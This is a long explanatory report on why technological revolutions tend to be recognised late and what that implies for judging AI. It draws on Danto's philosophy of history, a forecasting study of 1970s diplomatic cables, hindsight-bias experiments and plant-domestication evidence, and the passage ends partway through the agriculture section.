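# Why technological revolutions are recognised late, and what that means for adapting to AI

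## What counts as recognising a technological revolution

A technological revolution is a change in technology that lastingly alters how most people in a society produce and live. Agriculture and industrialisation are the standard examples, and many people add computers and the internet. It is often said that people living through these changes did not recognise them. The first farmers did not know they were beginning an age of farming, and the mill hands of the 1780s did not think they were living in the Industrial Revolution. People now make this point in arguments about artificial intelligence, usually to suggest that a revolution may already be under way without most people noticing.

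The history matters to those arguments more than one might expect. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) will transform society, and concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the machines. But the remark in its common form combines several claims, so one has to clarify what it means before testing the history.

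### Three versions of the claim

The American think tank R Street offers a typical illustration, an English day labourer who lived from 1760 to 1820. The labourer might well have heard of the new steam engines and spinning machines, but the labourer's own work, mostly digging ditches and carrying loads, never changed. This does not obviously show ignorance, because if the labourer's life had not changed by 1820, a labourer who thought so was right. To show a failure of recognition, one needs somebody who had good evidence of a large change and still missed it.

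Some revolutions happen faster. R Street also imagines a farmer's son born in Georgia in 1865, when mules pulled the family plough, who dies in 1945 after seeing electrified homes, aircraft and the atomic bomb. It is hard to believe that he noticed nothing. Both lives are invented, so they prove little, but they show that how noticeable a revolution seems depends heavily on which decades and people one picks.

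The mildest version of the claim is that a technological revolution gets its name late. People may notice plenty of change around them but only later see it as one thing with a name, as happened with the Industrial Revolution. A name in general use while most of the change still lay ahead would count against this. AI looks like such a case. *The Unfolding of a New Era*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that in Google's database of scanned books, use of the phrases "age of AI" and "era of AI" stayed nearly flat for 200 years and then jumped. But people can also name an age that never comes, so an early name counts as early recognition only if the change then happens.

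A stronger version of the claim is that contemporaries misjudge the size of the change, even though they may see it and name it. They expect far too little of it, or far too much. A body of estimates from the time that came close to what followed would count against this. One writer who was right would not be enough, because among hundreds of guesses a few will be right by luck.

The strongest version of the claim that technological revolutions are recognised late is that people at the time could not have judged a revolution's size from any evidence then available. A large number of bad forecasts would support this only weakly, because the forecasters may have been careless. A method that reliably picked out the important changes using only information from the time would refute it, even if nobody used the method then.

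People sometimes defend this strongest version with an observation about the period before the technology exists. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) says that technology can change the world "in ways that are unimaginable until they happen", and gives the electric light as an example. That may well be true of medieval people, but it doesn't apply to a city-dweller of 1900, who could see electric street lamps working and had to judge how far electric light would spread.

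The policy implications depend on which version is true. If only the name comes late, the delay matters little for policy, because a parliament can regulate factories without having a word for industrialisation. If people misjudge the size of a change but could do better, better measurement is worth funding. If no available evidence would have been enough, watching for the revolution is largely wasted effort, and plans have to work without anyone knowing whether one is under way. A society can also name a revolution early and badly misjudge its size, so the two kinds of recognition need separate evidence.

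### Where a revolution begins

The economist Carlota Perez has a more technical definition. In Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, a technological revolution is a cluster of radical breakthroughs that depend on one another and that have the capacity to transform the rest of the economy. Perez counts five since the 1770s and gives each an opening event:

- Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford (1771)
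- the test of the *Rocket* steam locomotive (1829)
- Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh (1875)
- the first Ford Model T (1908)
- Intel's microprocessor (1971)

In the International Monetary Fund magazine article *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) counts three industrial revolutions, built on steam, electricity and information technology, with AI as a possible fourth. The historian Ada Palmer, quoted by Raven in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, thinks the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI all belong to a single computer revolution.

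Whether AI counts as a separate revolution determines how late recognition was. If Palmer is right, AI is a new phase of a revolution that informed people agreed on long ago. If AI is a revolution of its own, it began much more recently and agreement is still forming. Perez also chose her opening events with hindsight. She counts the announcement of a chip in California in 1971 as a beginning because of what came after it.

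"General-purpose technology" is a narrower term than "technological revolution". It means a technology, such as electricity, that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. A revolution is a change in society, which can come decades after the technology. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam in Britain came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. In Perez's account, the cheap power behind the earliest mills came from improved water wheels. The data would have supported someone who denied in 1800 that steam had transformed the British economy, but that person would have been badly wrong to infer that it never would. Kishtainy sees AI in a similar position, as probably a general-purpose technology whose effect on productivity (output per hour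 worked) was still modest as of December 2025.

### Five dates and three lags

Separating five dates in the life of a technology clears up much of the confusion. Invention is when somebody first makes it work. Wide use comes when a large share of the people or firms that could use it do so. Its measurable effect begins when the change shows up in statistics such as productivity. Recognition comes when there is broad agreement among informed people that a major change is under way. The institutional response comes when a law or institution deals with the change in practice, so an unenforced statute does not count.

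These dates define three intervals. The adoption lag runs from invention to wide use, the recognition lag from the start of the change to its recognition, and the response lag from recognition to the institutional response. A cheap battery in an imaginary country serves as an example.

| Year | What happens | Date it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | A chemist builds the first working battery | Invention |
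| 1910 | The first factory sells batteries; historians later start the story here | Start of the change |
| 1925 | Half of all firms use them | Wide use |
| 1935 | Statisticians find faster growth in output per hour | Measurable effect |
| 1940 | Most informed people agree that batteries are remaking the economy | Recognition |
| 1952 | Inspectors begin to enforce a battery safety law | Institutional response |

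The adoption lag is 25 years, the recognition lag 30 and the response lag 12. But the recognition lag depends on where historians start the story. If they start in 1900, with the chemist, it is 40 years. If they start in 1925, on the ground that nothing much had changed before then, it is 15. The choice of date doesn't change what anyone in the imaginary country knew, so any figure for a recognition lag needs a starting date.

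The cut-off for wide use is also a matter of choice. According to figures cited by Perez, air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90% of new American cars, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. Both times would be shorter with a cut-off of 50%. Perez also estimates that public institutions typically take twenty to thirty years to copy methods of organisation that firms already use. This differs from the response lag, which runs from recognition to a working law or institution.

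The five dates need not follow the order of the table. Engineers in the imaginary country might have persuaded everyone by 1915, well before the statisticians had anything to measure. Something like this may be happening with AI. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, published in September, Lambert (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" but also described it as less than five years into a revolution that could take a century. Lambert is asserting a revolution before its effects reach most people, and whether this counts as early recognition or a false alarm depends on what happens next.

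### What people mean by AGI

People at least agreed on what steam power and electricity were, but AGI has no settled definition. *AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) sorts the many proposed definitions into three groups, according to whether they concern a system's effect on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a definition based on effect on the world is the one that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They object that no laboratory could test for this, because whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study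 for the research organisation RAND, use a very similar definition and treat it as a standard of task performance.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, used a criterion that depends partly on a system's internal workings. As Sun (2025) recounts in *agi (disambiguation)*, he wanted systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. Observers cannot easily look inside a system and find self-understanding, so they judge by its behaviour, and a system may behave in the right way without understanding itself.

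Performance on tests is the most common basis for recognition. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who divided human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted established psychological tests to score AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with especially weak results on long-term memory. This approach is very useful because it produces a number, but Kapoor and Narayanan worry that developers can build systems that do well on the tests without being much use outside them.

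The working definition of AGI given earlier, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, is closest to the test-based definitions and is vague in the same ways. Sun asks whether the machine has to beat some people or all of them, and whether negotiating a salary is a cognitive task. Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but it was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

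Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping the comparison with people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast AGI and similar terms, which direct attention to humanlike or very general systems, with "transformative AI", which is defined by its consequences. Sun quotes the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's definition, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is clear about what matters, but nobody can establish that transformative AI has arrived without first establishing that a technological revolution has occurred, so every delay in recognising the revolution also delays recognising transformative AI.

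### Capability, deployment and a changed society

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people tend to conflate when they talk about AGI arriving. The first is capability, which exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or everyday work incorporate that capability. The third is a changed society, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or relations between states become measurable at scale. These stages roughly match invention, wide use and measurable effect in the list of five dates.

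Distinguishing the stages resolves some disagreements. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different events. But people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing.

The stages happen at different times because a capable system is not enough to change society. Firms also have to design products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to decide what the law allows. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* describes agriculture as taking thousands of years to spread and industry as taking centuries, with a guess of decades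 for AI.

AI might well spread faster than electricity did. A company can send new software to customers everywhere almost at once, with no factories to rewire, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI systems might speed up their own deployment, which electricity never did. They warn decision-makers against assuming that the gaps will be as long as before.

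Which stage people need to recognise depends on their purpose. Someone planning job retraining can mostly watch for effects on employment. But someone worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to know when a dangerous capability first exists, because it can do harm before many people use the system that has it. Outsiders may have no way of knowing this, because the company that built the system may not have released it yet.

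## Whether contemporaries can judge what will matter: the argument and its tests

The American philosopher Arthur Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) offers a defence of the claim that nobody at the time could have judged the size of a technological revolution. Danto was writing about how a historian's knowledge differs from an eyewitness's, and his main example was a war. But if his argument works for wars, it should also work for inventions such as the steam engine.

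### Danto's ideal chronicler

Historians can truthfully write that the Thirty Years War began in 1618. People in Prague could know at the time that a war was beginning, but nobody could have known that it was the Thirty Years War, because nobody knew that the fighting would go on until 1648.

Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one (van den Akker, 2025, *Knowledge and Narrative*). For example, "Jones planted a prize-winning rose" describes the same event as "Jones is planting a rose", but it also refers to a prize awarded later, so it is true only if the rose won that prize.

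Danto then imagined an ideal chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, including what goes on in other people's minds, and who writes it all down at once. The chronicler can record plans and hopes, such as Jones's hope of winning a prize. The argument then goes as follows:

1. To state an event's historical significance is to relate it to later events.
2. A sentence that does this is true only if the later events happen.
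3. The chronicler knows everything up to the present and nothing after it.
4. So the chronicler cannot know, when an event happens, what its significance will be.

Perez's opening dates for her five revolutions all depend on narrative sentences. In 1771 the chronicler could have recorded every spindle in Arkwright's mill at Cromford, and what every investor and mill hand thought of the place, but not that Arkwright had just opened the first industrial revolution. More detail about 1771 would not have helped, because that claim depended on what happened in later decades.

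Contemporaries can still guess right. Van den Akker uses Danto's own book as an example. A reader in 1965 might have had decent grounds for predicting that it would become a classic, but the evidence that it is one, such as the new edition of 1985, did not exist yet.

### Certainty and good odds

Haddock (2008), in *Danto's Dialectic*, warns that this argument alone does not show that nobody can have historical knowledge of the future. To know that the war lasted thirty years, one has to know something about 1648, but it does not obviously follow that one has to live after 1648. Danto needs a further argument to show that.

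One of his two arguments is that statements about the future are not yet true, so nobody can know them. Haddock replies that this argument rests on a controversial view of what such statements express. The sentence "Argentina will invade the Falkland Islands", spoken in December 1980, may express only the tenseless proposition that Argentina invades at some time after that date, and there is no obvious reason why that proposition could not already be true.

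Danto also argues that people could act to falsify whatever anyone claimed to know about their future. A general who learns that historians will record his attack on Tuesday can attack on Monday. Haddock agrees that some beliefs about the future cannot be knowledge, because somebody could too easily make them false. But many future events are not in anyone's power to change, so at best Danto has shown that foreknowledge has limits. It seems that no one person could easily prevent a cheap and useful machine from spreading through thousands of competing firms.

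There is a simpler objection, and for practical purposes I think it is the decisive one.

Danto's argument rules out contemporaries knowing what would happen, but it does not rule out their estimating the odds well. A forecaster who gives something a 70% chance does not claim to know that it will happen. Similarly, the chronicler could write in 1618 that the war has a one-in-five chance of lasting more than twenty years without contradicting any of the four steps. If about a fifth of the events the chronicler gave those odds went on to happen, people could use the chronicle to plan.

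Danto could reply that significance also depends on what later historians care about, and that other people's future interests are very hard to put odds on. This is a good reply for history in general, but a weaker one for technological revolutions, which this report defines by how most people produce and live. "Within a century most people in Britain will not work on the land" is a forecast about the size of a change, and a person in 1780 already had all the words needed to make it.

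Danto's argument remains very influential among philosophers of history, but some recent papers dispute how much it shows. *What did Danto show?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why complete information about the present may not be enough. Sometimes the outcome is still open. When an animal population splits in two, nobody can yet tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on many later generations. In other cases the fact already exists, but people lack the concept they need to recognise it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils, and neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that glaciers had left there. Darwin later wrote that these signs were as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

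Either problem could delay the recognition of a technological revolution, but the remedies differ. If the outcome is still undecided, people can only wait or estimate probabilities. If they already have the evidence but lack a concept for understanding it, someone might supply that concept at any time.

*What did Danto show?* concludes that all this has negligible practical importance, since everyone already knows that open questions have to wait and that later ideas may overturn present ones. That seems right for historians and scientists who want to explain something, but the paper is about explanation and deliberately leaves out prediction. A government that has to decide this year whether to build more power stations cannot wait for the explanation, so it matters a great deal how good the available probability estimates are.

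In *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, Virmajoki (2025) objects that the thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. A woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter has a child in another country, though nothing about the woman herself has changed. Similarly, the peace of 1648 did not change anything that happened in 1618. In a reply to one of Danto's defenders, *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge*, Virmajoki adds that the truth that the war began in 1618 is timeless. On this view, the chronicler had a complete record of 1618 without knowing about 1648.

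### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have shown that, "for strictly logical reasons", nobody can predict the future course of history. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the proof: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so no such method can predict the course of history.

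Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which is partly right. Anyone who could predict in detail what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. But one can often predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing how. The growth of knowledge is also only one influence on history, though a strong one, so some features of the future may be predictable even if the science is not. Popper himself accepted that one can predict what would happen under stated conditions.

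Popper's argument is also strongest before an invention exists. It keeps some force afterwards, because the importance of an early steam engine still depended on improvements that nobody had made yet. His argument is therefore a reason to allow wide margins of error when judging a young technology, but not a reason to give up judging it.

### Two million diplomatic cables

How well contemporaries can judge what will matter is partly an empirical question, and Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tried to answer it with an archive in *Predicting history*. They point out that people recognise the importance of some events at once, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall. But a few famous successes don't show how good contemporary judgement is, because we also have to count the events that people hailed and then forgot, and those whose importance nobody noticed at the time.

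The test required a large collection of events, each judged once at the time and again decades later. They used 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, with each cable standing in for an event. Most of the cables deal with routine business such as officials' travel. The later judgement came from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record compiled by government historians, who had included 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

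Nobody in the 1970s had rated the cables for historical importance, so Risi and colleagues inferred a rating from how the senders had handled them. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and chose 22 pieces of information, such as a cable's level of secrecy and whether it was labelled for the attention of the president or secretary of state. They gave each piece a positive or negative weight, and a cable's importance score is the sum of its weights.

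The score did carry real information. Of the ten highest-scoring cables, eight concerned major events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. To measure its accuracy over the whole archive, the researchers set a cut-off and treated every cable above it as a prediction that historians would select that cable. Precision is the share of these flagged cables that the historians did select. Recall is the share of the selected cables that the score had flagged. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

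F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect set of predictions and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. A forecaster therefore cannot get a high F1 by calling everything historic or by naming only one safe case.

On a balanced sample, with one unselected cable for each selected one, the score's best F1 was 0.86. It fell to 0.33 with 50 unselected cables for each selected one, and to 0.24 with 100. On the full archive, where the ratio was 1,132 to one, it was 0.05, which is very poor but still nearly thirty times the F1 from flagging every cable.

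Risi and colleagues then built an approximation to Danto's chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model, made of many small decision trees, on the cables of 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices among them. The model had thousands of features to work with, including the subject matter of the text. They then tested it on the cables of 1979, of which historians had selected 168 out of 321,654. The results for both methods, with the percentages worked out from the counts, were:

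| 1979 cables | Importance score | Machine-learning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, and later selected | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not selected | 753 | 173 |
| Selected, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 17/770 = 2.2% | 27/200 = 13.5% |
| Recall | 17/168 = 10.1% | 27/168 = 16.1% |

Of the cables that the diplomats' handling marked as historic, about 98% were not ones that historians later wanted. The same was true of about 86% of the cables the model marked as historic, and the model missed five out of six of the cables that historians did want.

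### Why rarity produces so many false alarms

These figures make the diplomats look almost incompetent, but the importance score raised a false alarm on only 753 of 321,486 unselected cables, or about one in 427. Few doctors or smoke detectors do as well. The trouble is that there were so many unselected cables. If *p* is the share of cases that matter, *h* the share of those that a method catches, and *f* the share of unimportant cases that it flags by mistake, then

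precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates even if *f* is tiny too. One can see the effect by keeping each method exactly as accurate as it was in 1979 and changing only the number of unimportant cables around the 168 important ones:

| Unimportant cables per important one | Precision of importance score | Precision of model |
| --- | --- | --- |
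| 1 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 46% | 86% |
| 100 | 30% | 75% |
| 1,914 (the actual 1979 ratio) | 2.2% | 13.5% |

The researchers chose a new cut-off for each sample, so this calculation does not reproduce their F1 values. The quality of judgement is the same in every row of the table. For half of the cables it flagged to be important at the real ratio, the importance score would have had to wrongly flag only about one in 19,000 unimportant cables.

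Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". That is a little generous to Danto, who argued that even perfect information about the present would not be enough to judge what will matter. They found that significance was partly predictable. A cable flagged by the model was about 260 times as likely to be one of the historians' choices as a cable picked at random. But they also found that partial predictability is of little use when the important cases are very rare.

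The model may also have done better than its score suggests. Historians usually print only some of the cables on a given negotiation, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms were on the same subjects as its hits. Counting those 83 as correct would raise its precision to 55%, but its F1 only from 0.14 to 0.24, because it would still have missed so many of the printed cables. An automatic comparison of the texts, however, barely changed the precision.

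Some of the misses fit Danto's argument very well. One cable belonged to a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, and the model gave it the second-lowest score among the cables historians selected. Its importance comes largely from what later happened to gay rights and from later historians' interest in the subject.

A better model might have scored higher than 0.14 on the evidence available in 1979. This one represented each text crudely, as a mixture of 500 topics. Current language models represent text far better, but their training data covers the 1980s, so a fair rerun would need a model trained only on material from before 1980.

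A method with low precision can still help archivists decide where to look. According to Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), a version of the model tuned for this purpose discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those that historians had selected. At those rates, about 13,000 of the 1979 cables would remain, including about 134 of the 168 that historians had selected. Only about 1% of the remaining cables would be important, but an archivist could search them much faster than the full set.

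### From cables to technologies

The 2% figure can't be applied to people's judgements that a new technology is revolutionary, because it depends on the ratio of important to unimportant candidates, and nobody knows that ratio for technologies. If the candidates are all the patents of a given year, important ones may be even rarer than important cables. Important technologies are far more common among the twenty or thirty that informed people were already arguing about, so moderately good judgement could produce quite good predictions within that group.

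The importance score is also rather different from a forecast. A diplomat who marked a cable secret and urgent wanted a senior official to read it soon and others not to read it at all, but may have had no view about its place in history. The sociologist Emily Erikson, quoted in Scientific American, notes that selection depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians. Those historians were compiling a record of foreign policy, so a cable about a computer had little chance of being selected unless it touched on relations with another state.

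A bigger difference is that each cable in the test is judged once, on the information available when it was sent, while a technology keeps producing evidence. Someone who underrated electric light in its first year could revise the estimate in the second after looking at prices and the number of customers. The lag in recognising a technology depends on how quickly people make such revisions, which an archive of single messages cannot measure.

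The problem of rarity does apply to inventions. Few promising inventions prove revolutionary, so anyone who hails them all as revolutions will mostly be wrong, but waiting for overwhelming evidence means missing the early years of the real ones. Any assessment of contemporaries' judgement must therefore count the inventions they hailed by mistake as well as those they missed.

### Hindsight bias

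Another problem is that the people doing the assessing know how things turned out. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on it and reported them in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975).

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The others covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two people in psychotherapy. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

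Students who had heard nothing about the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Similarly, students who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had heard nothing. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had heard it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

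The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew of no outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Some of this may be reasonable. In a related study, Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the estimated chance of blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, that estimate should rise somewhat, because the draw is evidence about the mixture. Similarly, a British victory is some evidence that the British were strong. The error is thinking one would have given the higher figure beforehand.

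The second and third experiments tested for that error. In the second, 80 students read an outcome and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of people who had not known it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who knew an outcome made guesses for it that were 8.7 points higher than those of students who had been given no outcome.

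People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were during President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

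Replications have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. An earlier review of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), found a small effect overall, with a correlation of 0.17, which varied with how familiar people were with the task. The bias is probably real, but its size depends a lot on the setting, so the original 10.8 points is not a reliable general estimate.

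The bias affects judgments about technology much as it did those about the Gurkhas. Someone today reading the diary of a traveller who toured England in the 1780s would know that factories succeeded, so two lines about a cotton mill would stand out from forty pages about canals, harvests and a failed silk business. The diarist would then seem to have missed the Industrial Revolution despite obvious signs of it. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

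People who know what followed can therefore justifiably say that Arkwright's mill began something enormous, but they cannot infer that an intelligent visitor in 1771 should have said so. Hindsight bias also makes people overconfident, because someone who thinks the last revolution was obvious will tend to expect to notice the next one.

Hindsight bias makes a modern reader's impression that past observers were blind poor evidence that they were. Some of them may still have had excellent evidence and ignored it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

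For technology, such a reconstruction would start with everything that looked promising in a given year, including what later failed, and score what people wrote about each one at the time. This is feasible for periods with newspapers and patent records, but not for the first farmers, who left no writing. Researchers can only guess at their expectations from the remains of their crops.

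## Agriculture: what plant remains show about the pace of change

The first farmers left a lot of burnt grain and chaff. Archaeobotanists, who study plant remains from archaeological sites, use this material to estimate how fast crops changed, and so how much of the change one farmer could have seen.

### Smooth scars and rough scars

A ripe ear of wild wheat or barley breaks apart and drops its grain, so the plant sows itself. A domesticated ear holds its grain until somebody threshes it. Ears that break by themselves leave smooth scars on the pieces of the ear, while threshing leaves rough ones. Archaeobotanists count these scars in dated layers, and a rising share of rough scars means that more of the plants depended on people to sow them. A few rough scars are weak evidence of domestication, because about 10% of the scars in modern wild barley are also rough.

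Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues used this method at el-Hemmeh, a site in southern Jordan (*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, 2026). In layers from about 9400 to 8700 BCE, the barley and emmer (an early wheat) were still wild in form. In layers from about 7500 to 7000 BCE, most plants of both cereals held their grain.

Counts like these can leave a wide range of uncertainty. *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia* describes a re-examination of 7,958 pieces of wheat chaff from Nevalı Çori in Turkey, about 10,500 years old. Only 355 were undamaged. Of these, 243 were wild, 39 were domesticated and 73 were possibly domesticated, so the domesticated share was between 11% and 32%.

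Across south-west Asia, unusually large grains appear first, at many sites dated to about 9700 to 8700 BCE. Ears that hold their grain become dominant only by about 7500 to 6300 BCE. The gap is between 1,200 and 3,400 years, or 48 to 136 human generations of 25 years each.

The start of that span is less certain than the end. Archaeobotanists used to take large early grains as a sign of tilling, but Whitlam and colleagues found that the weeds growing among the early cereals were typical of untilled ground. Carbon isotopes in single grains also showed that larger barley grains had generally grown with more water, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation in grain size at el-Hemmeh. Some of what looked like the first evidence of farming may just reflect wet ground, although people probably managed these stands in other ways, such as keeping grazing animals off them.

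Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, give dates for the loss of shedding in individual crops. The last two columns follow from their figures:

| Crop | Period of change | Rise in share of non-shedding ears | Generations | Rise per generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barley | 9080–6200 BCE | 96.0 points | 115 | 0.8 points |
| Einkorn (another early wheat) | 9725–6660 BCE | 94.6 points | 123 | 0.8 points |
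| Rice | 5700–3500 BCE | 86.7 points | 88 | 1.0 points |

At the barley rate, a farmer who checked a thousand ears at the start of a forty-year working life and another thousand at the end would have found about 13 more that held their grain. A hot spring or a late harvest could easily have hidden a difference that small.

These are averages over many sites, and a village that got new seed from its neighbours may have seen a much faster change. The one local figure available for rice, though, again shows a change of about one point per generation. At Tianluoshan, near the lower Yangtze, the non-shedding share rose from 27% to 39% between about 6,900 and 6,600 years ago, according to *Early Domestication History of Asian Rice Revealed by Mutations and Genome-Wide Analysis*. However, Zheng, Crawford and colleagues (2016), in *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological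 rice*, interpret the site's rice as already mostly non-shedding 7,000 years ago.

### Selection without a plan

When people cut ripe cereals with a sickle, the jolt knocks some grain out of the brittle ears, so the grain they carry home comes disproportionately from ears that hold it. If they sow some of that grain, next year's field will contain slightly more plants that keep their grain. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Charles Darwin called this kind of process unconscious selection, in which people keep the individuals they value most "without a thought for altering the breed" (quoted in Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*).

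A simple calculation shows how weak the selection could have been. Let *p* be the share of non-shedding plants, and let *L* be the extra fraction of grain that the harvest loses from shedding ears. One year later the share is *p*′, where

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × 1 / (1 − *L*)

To go from 1% to 99%, the odds on the left have to grow 9,801-fold. If *L* is 4.5%, this takes about 200 years. If *L* is 0.3%, it takes about 3,060 years, roughly as long as einkorn took. The calculation assumes that people sow only from their own harvest and that no wild seed or pollen gets in. With mixing, even fairly strong selection could take thousands of years.

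The gap between theory and remains is especially large for rice. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compares simulations, in which sickle harvesting fixes the non-shedding trait within two centuries, with remains that suggest it took almost five thousand years. These figures are not fully comparable, because the two centuries come from Hillman and Davies's 1990 work on wheat and barley. The five thousand years also start from the first signs of rice cultivation, about 10,000 years ago, whereas the 2,200 years in the table cover only the main rise in non-shedding rice. Even those 2,200 years are about eleven times what the simulations predict.

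Part of the explanation may be that the first rice growers mostly didn't use sickles. Wang and colleagues examined 52 stone flakes under the microscope and found that 30 had been used to cut plants, and 28 of those also carried traces of rice. People had used the older flakes mainly to cut single ears, which makes sense for a plant whose grain ripens unevenly. Sickle cutting became the main method only around 8,000 years ago. Early growers may also have sown grain from the wrong part of the harvest, or planted close to wild rice. They had no strong reason to do better, because wild food was plentiful.

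Later crops changed faster. Kodo millet began as a weed in Indian fields, and its grains reached domesticated size within about 500 years, five or six times as fast as wheat, barley or rice. Fuller and colleagues infer that experienced farmers were by then selecting plants partly on purpose. This is plausible, but speed is only indirect evidence of intention, since change is also rapid in the sickle model, which involves no intention.

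### The case for a quick and deliberate start

Archaeologists once thought the whole transition to agriculture was rapid. *Human-Plant Coevolution* attributes the change of view to a richer archaeological record, which revealed long periods in which people grew plants that were still wild in form. A minority still argues that people who knew their plants well domesticated them quickly and deliberately.

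Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, argue that a slow rise in rough scars cannot measure the pace of domestication. Wild emmer has two versions of the gene that makes the ear brittle, one in each of its two sets of chromosomes. If a mutation disables just one, the top half of the ear breaks apart and the bottom half stays whole. One plant then leaves both smooth and rough scars, in proportions that depend partly on when people harvested it. Half-shedding plants are also easy to see. In April 2021, after a few days of extreme heat, Peleg and colleagues found extensive stands of them on Mount Gilboa in Israel. Foragers could have spotted such plants and chosen them for seed.

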